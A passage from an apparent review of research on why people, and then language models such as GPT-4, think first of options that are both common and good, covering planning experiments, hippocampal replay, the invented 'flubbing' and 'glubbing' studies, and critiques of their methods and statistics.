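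Volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss. Stopping early lost them no points in the group with losses of 140, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. It lost them points in the other two groups, and the most points in the group with losses of 70. All three groups stopped early to about the same extent.

The researchers measured it by fitting a model in which planning stops with one probability after a large loss and another after any other move, and everything beyond that point counts as zero. Suppose that one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, for a total of 70, while another gains 20. If a person stops at the loss with probability s, the first route seems on average to be worth

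−70 + (1 − s) × 140 = 70 − 140s

This falls below 20 when s exceeds 0.36. Above that value, the person tends to prefer the worse route without having decided that the gain was not worth the loss.

The stopping rule explains the volunteers' choices better than loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, although loss aversion could produce similar choices. A loss of 100 would have to feel like 240 for that loss followed by a gain of 140 to seem as bad as the loss alone. Huys and colleagues estimated that their volunteers weighted large losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, so a loss of 100 would feel like 140 and the two moves would seem to cancel out. Models with the stopping rule also fitted better than models with loss aversion alone, and adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.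 The best model matched 91% of the volunteers' choices, against 77% for one that assumed full planning.

Huys and colleagues call this pruning *Pavlovian*, meaning that it works like a reflex and persists even when it does harm. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food, even when each peck cancels the food. However, when only a few moves remained, volunteers in the group with losses of 70 would accept the loss to reach the gain that followed, though they often failed to do so when the same moves came at the end of a longer sequence.

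The experiments with dinners and months concern whether an option comes to mind at all. Pruning affects how far people follow an option, but its effect on the consideration set is similar, because people may never fully evaluate a plan that is excellent overall but has a painful step in the middle.

### The first moves of experts

Experts often seem to think of a good option straight away. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, asked chess players to think aloud about difficult positions, and the first moves they mentioned were much better than random legal moves. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take the First*, showed handball players videos of an attack that froze at the moment of decision. The players named the first option that came to mind, listed others, and then picked the one they thought best. The options they named earliest tended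 to be the best, and players who listed fewer options tended to do better. Johnson and Raab concluded that taking the first option that comes to mind is a good heuristic in a familiar task.

A good option may come to mind first for reasons other than its value. A strong chess player has seen similar positions thousands of times and may remember the usual move. Or the player may notice an undefended piece, which suggests a move. The move may also have a high cached value because it has won games before. These causes are nearly impossible to separate in an expert, because the usual move, the move that training makes obvious and the move that wins tend to be the same. Separating them would require something like the experiment with months, in which the researchers assigned the values at random.

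Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, give a different reason why people who list fewer options do better. They propose that people behave more like Simon's satisficer and stop when they find a good option, whereas the cook and the simulated agents in the previous sections chose the number of candidates in advance.

Suppose that half of all options are good, that options come to mind in random order, and that everyone stops at the first good one. Then a list of one option contains only a good one, a list of two contains one bad and one good, and a list of three contains two bad and one good. The share of good options falls from 100% to 50% to 33% as the lists get longer, even though nobody's first option was better than chance. In this example, a good first option causes a short list, not the other way round.

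Two experiments support this account. Nelle and Cushman reanalysed answers from 811 people who had looked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Each step closer to z made people about 7% more likely to stop at that month, so a month whose third letter was ten places later was about twice as likely to end the search. In a new experiment, people memorised 13 unrelated nouns and then looked for one whose third letter was close to a or z. A word's third letter predicted whether people stopped after thinking of it, but not whether it came to mind.

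Stopping at the first good option explains why short lists are better, but it would make the last option on a list the best. Johnson and Raab found that handball players' earlier options were better, which still suggests that the players thought of options in a useful order.

Stopping could also have affected the dinner experiment, but it would not explain the main result. People presumably stopped once they had found a dish that suited the dental restrictions, since suitability drove their choices. Their lists would then contain more suitable dishes than the search itself had favoured, which would inflate the coefficient of 0.16 for suitability but not the larger one for liking.

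### Replay in the hippocampus

Rats can't report what comes to mind, but neuroscientists can record brain activity that may correspond to it. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the animal were running along a path again. This is called *replay*, and the sequence can run forwards or backwards.

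Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, treat each replayed step as a chance to update the value the animal has stored for a move. A pause has room for only a few updates, so the animal should start with the most useful. They rank the memories by

priority = gain × need

*Need* is the number of times the animal expects to be in that place, with later visits counting for less. *Gain* is the extra reward the animal can expect per visit because the update changes what it does there. It equals the value of the new behaviour minus that of the old, both calculated with the updated values.

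A hypothetical rat runs a maze with four junctions. At the first three in the table, it believes left and right are each worth 1 unit and takes them equally often. At the fourth, it believes right is worth 5 units and left is worth 1, and it always turns right.

| Junction | What the memory shows | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Right is worth 1.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Far | Right is worth 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
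| Shock | Right is worth −3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Feeder | Right is worth 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At the far junction, a rat that kept turning each way half the time would average 2 units. After the update it always turns right and gets 3, so the gain is 1. At the shock junction, the old behaviour would average −1, while the rat now always turns left and gets 1. That gain of 2 is the largest, so the memory of the shock comes first. The feeder has by far the highest value and the rat goes there most often, but learning that it is even better doesn't change the rat's behaviour. That memory therefore comes last, whereas a filter based on cached value would have put it first.

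The same rule produces both directions of replay. When a rat finds unexpected food, updating is at first useful only for the last step before the food. That update makes the step before it worth updating, so replay runs backwards from the food. Before a run, need matters more because the rat will soon pass through the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards from the rat's position. This agrees with recordings from rats on tracks, in which backward replay is common at the end of a run and forward replay at the start. The rule also explains why, in one experiment, more food at one end of a track increased backward replay there but had little effect on forward replay. It also explains why rats replay a path towards a place where they once received a shock, and then avoid that place.

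Most of these recordings existed before the theory, so they are a weaker test of it than new predictions would be. Mattar and Daw describe what an ideal animal would do. A real brain could only approximate this, because calculating the gain exactly requires knowing the result of an update before making it. Researchers also only infer that a rat is considering the path it replays.

Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, tracked people's eyes while they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had earlier seen the relevant items, and where they looked influenced their choices. A neural network trained on the same task reproduced both the choices and the eye movements by learning to weigh the effort of retrieving a memory against the expected benefit.

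Replay ranked this way favours anything, good or bad, that would change a decision. By contrast, Huys and colleagues' volunteers stopped thinking ahead when they reached a large loss, even when looking past it would have earned them more.

### Memory search as an alternative to value

People asked to think of crimes think of murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad and far more common. Mills and Phillips use this example in *What comes to mind? Samples from relevance-based feature spaces* (2022) to argue that value does not generally determine which options people think of. They think people search memory along whichever features matter most for the kind of thing they are trying to think of, which may be how much they like a food or how serious a crime is.

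They tested this on seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs, vegetables and chain restaurants. First, 123 people listed ten members of each category. A second group compared pairs of members, such as a panther and an owl, to produce a list of features that people use to tell members apart. A third group rated how well each feature described each member. The researchers then checked which features predicted how often a member came to mind. Striking animals, for example, came to mind more often than others, and quiet ones less often. Many of the predictive features were unrelated to value, such as being active by day, or negatively related to it, such as being dangerous.

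Another 300 people then had 30 seconds to list as many category members with a particular feature as they could. Mills and Phillips used the speed and number of answers to measure how relevant the feature was. The more relevant a feature was, the better it predicted what had come to mind in the first study. The correlation was 0.61 across all categories, and ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

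Some of that correlation may be built into the method. If lions and tigers come to mind easily for any reason, such as appearing often in children's books, people will be quick to list dangerous animals, and danger will count as a relevant feature. The study also measured features that the categories already had, so it cannot show that relevance makes things come to mind.

Even so, the theory offers another explanation for the experiment in which people thought of good meals while looking for bad ones. Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, found that people think by default of the members favoured by a category's features, and have only limited control over this. If liking is the main feature by which people organise foods in memory, well-liked dishes would come to mind even during a search for bad ones, without any separate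 store of cached values.

Other work on memory suggests that each thought cues the next. *Sequential consumer choice as multi-cued retrieval* reports that online grocery shoppers tended to choose items similar to the one they had just chosen, and that this similarity predicted how quickly they chose. Familiar order also influenced how people thought of the months. In the data that Nelle and Cushman reanalysed, 31% thought of January first, compared with the 8% expected by chance, and 14% went through the months strictly in calendar order.

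Memory and value can also act together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, propose that people assign values only to options they have retrieved from memory. Morris and colleagues accept that memory plays a large part, and suggest that people in the dinner experiment partly searched for foods that were "crispy" or "dry", which would explain why suitability had any effect. They claim that cached value helps where memory has no convenient index. For example, few people can search their memory for months by third letter.

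The experiment with months remains the best evidence that value has an influence of its own, because the researchers assigned the points at random, so natural similarity between the months could not have produced the result. A defender of the memory account could still argue that 132 rounds of earning points had made the points a relevant feature of each month. Mills and Phillips suggest teaching people a new category and varying which of its features are useful to know. In one such experiment, people would learn about invented foods, some of them poisonous, and would earn money only for spotting the poisonous ones. When people later list the foods they remember, the good foods should still come first if cached value determines what comes to mind, whereas the poisonous foods should come first if relevance does.

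## Experiments on the first number that comes to people's minds

The experiments in the previous section could show that value matters but not how far it shifts an answer, because a dish or a month either comes to mind or doesn't. Numbers lie on a scale, so researchers can measure this shift directly by asking people which number is average, which is ideal and which comes to mind first. Bear and colleagues did this in 2018, first with everyday quantities and then with the invented hobby described earlier.

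### Forty everyday quantities

The human figures for television given earlier come from this study, which covered 40 quantities, from hours of sleep to parking tickets. Each person in one group of 100 estimated either averages or ideals, but not both, so that the questions would not invite a comparison. Another 100 people saw a short phrase naming each quantity and typed the first number that came to mind while an on-screen clock counted down from five seconds. Each person answered for 20 of the 40 quantities.

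| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| A country's international conflicts per decade | 11.67 | 1.36 | 4.15 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69 | 7.84 | 7.32 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 4.00 | 5.58 | 6.33 |
| Calories eaten a day | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 |
| Cups of coffee a day | 2.21 | 1.84 | 2.72 |
| Drinks a fraternity member has in a weekend | 11.12 | 6.63 | 15.64 |

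For 29 of the 40 quantities, the first number that came to mind was on the same side of the average as the ideal. It fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of these, and went past the ideal for exercise, calories and phone calls to parents. For the remaining eleven quantities, including coffee and fraternity drinking, it was on the opposite side of the average from the ideal. Fraternity members are best known for heavy drinking, so the first number for them, 15.64 drinks, looks more like the result of a search along a category's most relevant feature, as Mills and Phillips propose, than of a search for something good.

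Bear and colleagues compare the 26 first numbers that fell between the average and the ideal with the 13 they would expect by chance, reasoning that a number can also fall above or below that interval. This baseline is easy to beat. First numbers that scattered around the average without regard to the ideal would seldom stray as far as the ideal, so they would land between the two almost half the time. The 29 first numbers on the ideal's side of the average are better evidence, since chance would give 20. In a regression, averages had a coefficient of 0.77 and ideals 0.18, so the first numbers depended mostly on people's sense of what is usual.

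Several things other than value could have produced this pattern. For 33 of the 40 quantities the ideal was below the average, so anything that makes first numbers low would look like a pull towards the ideal. For example, a few people who watch television all day raise the average, but the first number that comes to mind may be a more common, smaller amount. A general tendency towards low numbers would not explain why the first number was above the average for six of the seven quantities with an ideal above the average, but seven quantities is a small sample.

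The wording is also a problem. The question about averages was about the hours of television a person "watches", while the question about ideals was about the hours "for a person to watch". The question about first numbers used the same phrase as the one about ideals, without the word "ideal", so some people may have taken it as a request for advice. Others may have thought of their own habits, which they might believe are better than average.

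People's ideals depend partly on what they think is common. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a 2023 review, describes a survey in 30 European countries in which adults tended to judge questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, more justifiable when they thought it was more common. Estimates of the ideal therefore partly reflect frequency, and some of the effect of value estimated in a regression may be due to frequency instead.

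### An invented hobby

Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing", about which nobody had habits or memories. They told half of their 400 participants that doctors advise people to flub as much as possible, and the other half that flubbing more than a few minutes a week carries serious health risks. Each participant then saw how long 100 people had flubbed in the past week, one amount at a time, with a health grade from A+ to D- beside it. For participants told that more flubbing was healthier, amounts above 80 minutes earned an A+ and amounts below 20 a D-. The grades were reversed for the other half. The researchers then asked participants, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind, and after that for an estimate of the average.

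This design rules out most alternative explanations. The researchers chose the amounts, so they knew exactly how common each one was. Both halves of the participants saw the same 100 amounts, so a lopsided distribution could not make their answers differ. The researchers also decided at random who would see which grades, which separates what is good from what is common. That separation isn't possible with television or coffee. The remaining worry is that people who had just read 100 health grades may have thought the question was about how long they should flub.

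First numbers averaged 60.5 minutes when more was healthier and 33.8 when less was. People's estimates of the average also differed, at 49.5 and 40.8 minutes. People may have misremembered the amounts in the direction of the ideal, or the first number, which they had just typed, may have influenced their estimates. In both groups, the first numbers were shifted significantly further towards the ideal than the estimates were.

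Any label attached to the amounts, even one unrelated to health, might have had some effect. Bear and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with 101 people. One group again learned that long sessions were unhealthy, this time from labels running from "Very Good" to "Very Bad". The other group saw equivalent labels for the altitude at which each person had flubbed, which made no difference to how enjoyable flubbing was. First numbers averaged 34.6 minutes with the health labels and 41.2 with the altitude labels, a barely significant difference (p = 0.038). The altitude group's first numbers were also about four minutes below its estimate of the average, 45.1 minutes. That gap could be chance or a small effect of having any label.

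In a 2020 journal article, the team, now joined by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, described a version with 1,200 people and a third ideal, in the middle of the range. People's first numbers differed from estimated averages when the ideal was high or low, but not when it was in the middle. This counts against the possibility that grades only distracted people or drew their attention to extreme amounts, because the middle ideal should then have affected the answers too. Sivaprasad and colleagues later adapted the design for language models.

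### Adding, multiplying and the softmax version

Because the researchers had set both the frequencies and the grades, they could ask how the two combine. They compared three formulas for the chance that an amount x comes to mind:

- frequency alone: p(x) + C
- additive: w₁ × p(x) + w₂ × g(x) + C
- multiplicative: p(x) × g(x) + C

Here p(x) is how common the amount was, g(x) is how good it was, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and C is a small constant that allows for people who type any number at all. Goodness has a maximum of 1. When more was healthier, the curve that fitted best below 80 minutes was

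g(x) = exp(0.084 × (x − 80)) + 0.047

The best test of these formulas came from the half of the participants who saw amounts clustered around 35 and 75 minutes, instead of a bell curve centred on 45. In this second set, hardly anyone flubbed for 55 minutes. With the fitted curve, g is about 0.07 at 35 minutes, 0.17 at 55 and 0.70 at 75. The multiplicative formula therefore makes 75 about ten times as likely as 35 to come to mind, although the two were about equally common, and gives 55 almost no chance. The additive formula gives 55 some chance because of its goodness alone, and gives a higher chance to amounts above 90 minutes, which were excellent for health but almost never flubbed.

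Across the 396 usable answers, the multiplicative formula gave a typical answer a probability about 21% higher than the additive formula did, even though the additive formula had two more adjustable parameters. The probability was about 31% higher than under frequency alone. The 21% advantage compounds with each answer, so the evidence ratio favouring the multiplicative formula over the additive one exceeded 10^32.

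The formula fit especially well when the amounts fell in two clusters. People's answers followed the clusters, so they look more like draws from a reweighted memory of the amounts than compromises between a calculated average and an ideal. Such a compromise might have been 65, an amount that few people had flubbed. The fit was slightly worse for the bell curve, because people's answers favoured healthy amounts even more than the formula predicted.

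The 2020 article adds a softmax version, which combines frequency and goodness as in the earlier formula p(x) × exp(v(x)) and fitted better than the other two versions. The 2018 fit was already similar, because the curve above is an exponential with a floor of 0.047. One step up in grade corresponded to five minutes. Ignoring the floor, each step therefore multiplied an amount's chance of coming to mind, relative to how common it was, by exp(0.084 × 5), or about 1.5.

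The better fit of the softmax version supports this pattern, in which bad amounts become rare but never impossible. It doesn't show that anyone's mind computes exponentials or products, because each participant gave only one first number and the curves describe the whole group. The group's answers would also follow a product with a floor if some people ignored the grades while others strongly favoured healthy amounts among those they had seen.

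### Judgements of what is normal

The first-number experiments grew out of work on what people consider normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, with each person estimating the average, the ideal or a "normal" amount. People put average television viewing at 4.00 hours a day, the ideal at 2.34 and the normal amount at 3.03. The normal amount lay between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities. The coefficients for the normal amount were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal, so the ideal appears to count for more when people judge what is normal than when they type the first number they think of.

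Here too there were exceptions, where the number people called normal did not fall between the average and the ideal. For example, people thought a doctor runs 17.8 minutes late on average and should ideally run 4.0 minutes late, but they gave 18.5 minutes as normal. When the study was repeated with more people, three of the six exceptions occurred again. Bear and Knobe concluded that something besides the average and the ideal must influence what people call normal.

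They then tested for the same mixture without using the word "normal". Another 101 people rated whether particular amounts were large or small, and the researchers estimated the amount at which ratings changed from "small" to "large". For television this was 3.83 hours, slightly below the supposed average. But across all 20 quantities, the ideal's coefficient was only 0.04, compared with 0.97 for the average. The amounts people rated were always centred on the average, which may have kept the point of change close to it.

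An experiment with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", gave a clearer result. The 302 participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. The researchers picked the best length at random for each participant. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and their settings leaned towards the best length. Others adjusted it to show an average stagnar, and their settings leaned slightly away from the best length. Since both groups had seen the same kind of display, misremembered lengths are very unlikely to explain why the first group leaned towards the best one.

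### Does "best example" mean "the best one"?

Bear and Knobe also asked which members of a category are most typical. They wrote 48 short descriptions, six for each of eight categories such as dogs, salads and grandmothers, and 542 people rated them. One described a grandmother who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy and prefers to be alone. People rated her the most average of the six, but they thought a sweet one who knits and tells stories was more prototypical.

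*Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* (Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2019) summarises an objection that Kim and Murphy raised to this kind of research in 2011. People asked for "the best example" of a grandmother may think they are being asked for the best grandmother, and then name an ideal one regardless of what they think is typical. Kim and Murphy ran a series of studies that guarded against this misunderstanding and found that adults treated average members as the representative ones, even for categories defined by a goal, where ideals should matter most.

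Bear and Knobe's study partly addresses this objection, because only a third of the people who rated typicality judged whether each description was a "good example". The rest judged whether it was "paradigmatic" or "prototypical", and neither word implies quality. The three sets of ratings agreed fairly well (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.80), but the researchers averaged them into a single score, so "good example" still contributes to their main result. The stagnar experiment addresses the objection more fully, since "normal" is hard to mistake for "best". So does the flubbing experiment, where the question about first numbers doesn't mention examples.

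Foster-Hanson and Rhodes avoided the ambiguous phrase in another way. In their first study, some people awarded a prize to the best cheetah, skunk or giraffe, while others chose an animal for a book that would teach a stranger from another planet about its kind. Young children tended to choose extreme animals for the book, such as the fastest cheetah, and a preference for average ones emerged gradually with age. But when the animals were unfamiliar, people of all ages, including adults, chose ones with an extreme form of a feature if they had learned that it helped the animal survive. An ideal in this sense, such as the stinkiest skunk, need not be good for people. Some of what looks like a preference for good examples may therefore be a preference for examples with a lot of whatever the category is known for.

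In experiments by Rein, Markman and Goldwater, people judged how well a fact about one member of a category would generalise to the rest. They relied most on average members, even in categories where they had rated the ideal member as more typical.

### Learning only what is bad

The flubbing experiments did not show whether people confuse what is good with what is common, or keep the two apart and blend them only in their first thoughts. *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) compared these possibilities in 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults. Participants learned about an invented tool that came in different lengths, and whether longer or shorter ones were better. Some then used a slider to show the first length that came to mind, while others used it to predict the length of a tool picked at random.

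The true mean was 40 on the slider's scale. According to the article's *Supplementary tables*, the first lengths that came to adults' minds averaged 73 when longer was better and 22 when shorter was better. Their predictions for a random tool averaged 44 and 38, a difference too small to count as an effect. Adults can thus set aside what they know is good when asked for a random draw, which counts against the idea that their first thoughts simply reveal what they believe to be common. Children aged six and seven were much less able to do this, and their predictions averaged 61 and 34.

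In a second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues told some participants only which tools were better and others only which were worse. Learning which tools were better shifted the first lengths that came to mind towards the ideal in all three age groups (six to seven, eight to nine, and adult). Learning which were worse had no effect in any group. The participants had understood what they were told, since adults who had to show the worst tool set the slider near 13 if shorter was worse and near 88 if longer was worse.

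The simple product formula does not predict this. If better tools have a value of 1 and the others 0, describing the same tools negatively might change those values to 0 and −1. Every exp(v) then shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, so the first lengths should be the same. Either people don't convert "worse" into values in this way, or something besides value draws their attention to the tools described as better.

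In *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, a 2024 conference abstract, the same researchers concluded that the effect comes specifically from information about what is good. This seems right for the youngest group, the six- and seven-year-olds. With negative information, their first lengths averaged 60.5 when longer was better and 60.8 when shorter was better. Adults' averages with negative information were 54 and 37, a difference in the expected direction but about half as large as with positive information. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 30, so the study could easily have missed a weaker effect.

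Similarly, in Morris and colleagues' months experiment, the months that lost people fewer points were not clearly more likely to come to mind. The flubbing grades cannot settle the question, because they ran from A+ to D-, so people learned what was good and what was bad at once. The general claim that people think of what is likely and good is therefore too broad. Adults' first answers lean towards what they have learned is good, but it is uncertain whether they also lean away from what they have learned is bad. The second tendency is the relevant one for most of the 40 everyday quantities, since the ideal number of lies, parking tickets or drunk drivers is low only because these things are bad.

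## Experiments on language models with an invented activity

A language model's training data includes a lot about television and exercise, so a shift in its answers about them could have many causes. Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided this problem by adapting the flubbing experiment for GPT-4. They called the hobby "glubbing" and put all the necessary information about it, including which amounts were good, in the prompt.

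### The basic experiment

Each prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, drawn from the same normal distribution as in the flubbing experiment (mean 45, standard deviation 15), with a grade after each number, as in "43:C". The model then had to give one sample number between 0 and 100. In one condition the best grades went to high numbers, in another to low numbers, and in a control condition to numbers near the mean. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and then repeated all three with numbers in two clusters instead of one.

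They also asked GPT-4 for the average of the numbers, because a low sample might otherwise only reflect a wrong estimate of that average.

| Best grades | Average, one cluster | Sample, one cluster | Average, two clusters | Sample, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High numbers | 44.94 | 46.72 | 44.97 | 47.43 |
| Low numbers | 44.99 | 36.50 | 45.03 | 41.26 |
| Numbers near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 | 44.94 | 44.95 |

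GPT-4 reported the average almost perfectly, but its samples were skewed towards the better grades. With one cluster, alpha was 1.8 hours when high numbers were best and 8.5 hours when low numbers were best.

To check whether these gaps could be due to chance, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank. The test pairs each of the 100 samples with each of the 100 reported averages, giving 10,000 pairs. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the sample would be the larger number in about half of the pairs. The share differed significantly from half both when high numbers were best (p = 0.003) and when low numbers were best (p < 0.001). The samples did not differ significantly from the numbers on the list in the control condition (p = 0.52), or when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random.

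GPT-4's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but by different amounts. People's first numbers for flubbing were 11.0 minutes above their own estimates of the average when more flubbing was healthier, and 7.0 minutes below when less was healthier. GPT-4's shift was much smaller than people's in the first case and slightly larger in the second.

### Other averages, ideals, words and models

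Reversing the grades shows only that the samples move in the right direction. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore also moved the best-graded number in steps of ten, with grades falling off on both sides of it. They did this at nine means, from 45 to 845, and at each one the average sample rose with the best-graded number. A model that only went a little higher after reading praise and a little lower after reading a warning would not follow the best-graded number in this way.

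The size of the shift was much less regular. In another set of runs, the researchers used six means from 45 to 545 and made either high or low numbers best. All twelve average samples fell on the ideal's side of the mean, but the distance ranged from 1 to 44 hours. The largest shift was at a mean of 445 with high numbers best, where samples averaged 489. If the standard deviation was still 15, only about one value in 600 would be at least that high, so those answers are very unlikely to have been draws from the list, even biased ones.

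The researchers got similar results when they replaced "glubbing" with ten other invented words, such as "blorfing" and "snorpixing", and when they described glubbing as good or bad for fitness, mental wellbeing, social skills, creativity or sleep. However, the results for these descriptions contain an error somewhere. The means and standard deviations for social skills and creativity are identical to two decimal places, but the p-values differ, which the same data could not produce.

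Other models gave mixed results. The table shows average samples for GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5, two Llama models from Meta, and two models from Mistral AI.

| Model | Low numbers best | Control | High numbers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
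| Mistral-7b | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

The first four rows resemble the original result, although the upward shift for Llama-2-7b was not significant. Anthropic's Claude Opus also showed significant differences in both conditions. The two Mistral AI models gave samples above the average even when low numbers were best. For Mixtral this difference was significant, and Sivaprasad and colleagues list it as such, but it counts against their theory because the samples were further from the ideal than the average was. Something seems to have raised these models' answers in both conditions, but their samples were still seven to eight hours higher when high numbers were best than when low numbers were.

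The reported averages for these models also look too accurate. They varied from run to run with a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 1.9 hours, about as much as the true averages of freshly drawn lists would vary (15/√100 = 1.5). GPT-4's reported averages varied by almost 5 hours in the tests with other descriptions. A model as small as Llama-2-7b is unlikely to average 100 numbers so exactly without intermediate steps, so these figures may be the true averages of the lists rather than the models' answers. If so, nobody checked whether the smaller models had understood the lists.

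### What else differed between the prompts

The full prompts in the appendix differ in more than their numbers and grades, although Sivaprasad and colleagues describe them as otherwise identical. When high numbers are best, the prompt begins with doctors advising patients to glub as much as possible. When low numbers are best, it begins with doctors warning that glubbing for more than a few minutes a week carries serious health risks. The control prompt doesn't mention doctors.

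The human experiment also combined medical advice with grades, but its amounts were in minutes. GPT-4's printed list is in hours, so the warning applies to every number on it except a single zero.

The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the grades from that of the advice. This hardly matters for the general claim that samples lean towards whatever the prompt presents as good, because advice and grades both convey what is good. It matters more for the product formula, in which each number has its own value. The medical warning at the start of the prompt also makes it more likely that GPT-4 treated the instruction to pick a number as a request for a sensible one, which would make 36.5 a cautious recommendation instead of a biased sample. Testing grades without advice and advice without grades would help to settle this.

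The printed lists also differ, averaging 44.1 when high numbers are best, 42.1 when low numbers are best and 45.8 in the control. Differences of this size are normal for lists of 100 random numbers, and they would cancel out if each run used a new list. Each run does seem to have used a new list, because GPT-4 reported an average of 45.0 when low numbers were best, and the correct average for the printed list would have been 42.1.

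The grades were also asymmetrical. On the printed lists, 26 of the 100 numbers get some kind of A when low numbers are best, but only 10 do when high numbers are best. A model that tended to pick well-graded numbers would have had more of them to choose from at the low end. This and the strongly worded warning may partly explain why the downward shift was almost five times the upward one.

The imbalance also depends on how the request for a number is worded. Across ten other wordings, from "Select a number of glubbing hours" to a request for the first number that comes to mind, the downward shift ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 hours and the upward shift from 1.5 to 2.8. The upward shift was larger for five of the ten. The original figures are therefore not evidence that GPT-4 is more sensitive to warnings than to praise. The direction of the shift was much more reliable, since all 20 averages moved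 toward the ideal.

### A random draw or a typical value

The full prompts include the instruction "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours", which sounds more like a request for a typical value than for a random draw. The spread of the answers suggests that GPT-4 often gave typical values. When glubbing was good for fitness, the samples had a standard deviation of 6.0 hours, much closer to that of the reported averages (4.9) than to that of the list (15). Across all five descriptions, the standard deviation was 6 to 9 hours when high numbers were best and 10 to 12 hours when low numbers were best.

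The Mann-Whitney test can easily miss such a difference. Suppose a list has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and a model's samples have the same mean but a standard deviation of 6. A random sample is then larger than a random number from the list exactly half the time, so the test will usually find no difference, even though about 16% of the numbers on the list are below 30, compared with 0.6% of the samples. The control result therefore shows that GPT-4's samples had the right centre. It does not establish Sivaprasad and colleagues' conclusion that the model could reproduce the distribution.

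The spread was wider when low numbers were best, possibly because GPT-4 gave a typical value in most runs and a healthy recommendation in the rest, without blending the two in any single answer. If two thirds of the answers were close to 45 and one third were close to 25, their mean would be 38.3 and their standard deviation about 11. The actual figures for the fitness warning were 38.2 and 12.2. Publishing the individual answers would show whether they fall into these two groups.

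As with flubbing, the researchers report only averages for the lists with two clusters, so the results don't show whether the answers followed the clusters, as random draws would, or fell between them. They also don't say how large each cluster was. The clusters are around 35 and 65 and the stated mean is 45, which requires twice as many numbers in the lower cluster as in the upper one. Random draws would therefore come from the lower cluster 67% of the time. If GPT-4 did draw from the clusters, it chose the lower one 79% of the time when low numbers were best and 59% of the time when high numbers were best.

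If GPT-4 was giving typical values, it still had a value bias, because the typical value of a list centred on 45 is about 45 whatever grades the numbers have. This reading undermines only the stronger claim that value shifts a whole distribution from which the model draws. If GPT-4 was giving recommendations, however, there would be no bias to explain.

The best evidence against that second reading comes from one of the ten alternative wordings. It asked for one person's glubbing hours and told the model to make sure that the sample followed the distribution, so the model is unlikely to have taken this as a request for advice. The samples still averaged 42.9 hours when low numbers were best, 2.1 below the reported average, and 47.8 hours when high numbers were best, 2.8 above the reported average. A shift of two to three hours is therefore a safer estimate of GPT-4's bias in this task than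 the original 8.5.

### How well models draw from a stated distribution

Models also fail to draw random numbers correctly when no number is better than another. Research on these failures shows how far samples deviate from the correct distribution for reasons unrelated to value.

In 2023, Renda and colleagues asked Llama models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with up to ten examples in the prompt. Errors shrank with more examples and with larger models. An instruction-tuned version of the smallest model did worse than the original. The 100 examples in the glubbing prompts should therefore help, but GPT-4 is also a tuned model, and the tuning may make its samples less accurate.

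Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, confirmed the effect of tuning by calculating the exact probability that a model gives to each number when asked for a random one, instead of counting samples. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from an even spread. The most extreme example was a small Google model choosing numbers from 1 to 30. An even spread would have required moving 13.5% of the base version's probability to other numbers, compared with 96.6% for the tuned version, which chose 17 practically every time. Tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten or the two ends of the range. Between 1 and 100, their most common top choice was 42.

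Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same favourite in GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. They also asked it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A every time, although it gave the correct proportions when asked to describe the distribution. GPT-4 also reported the average of the glubbing hours correctly, although its samples were skewed. So a gap between what a model reports and what it samples is not by itself evidence of a value bias.

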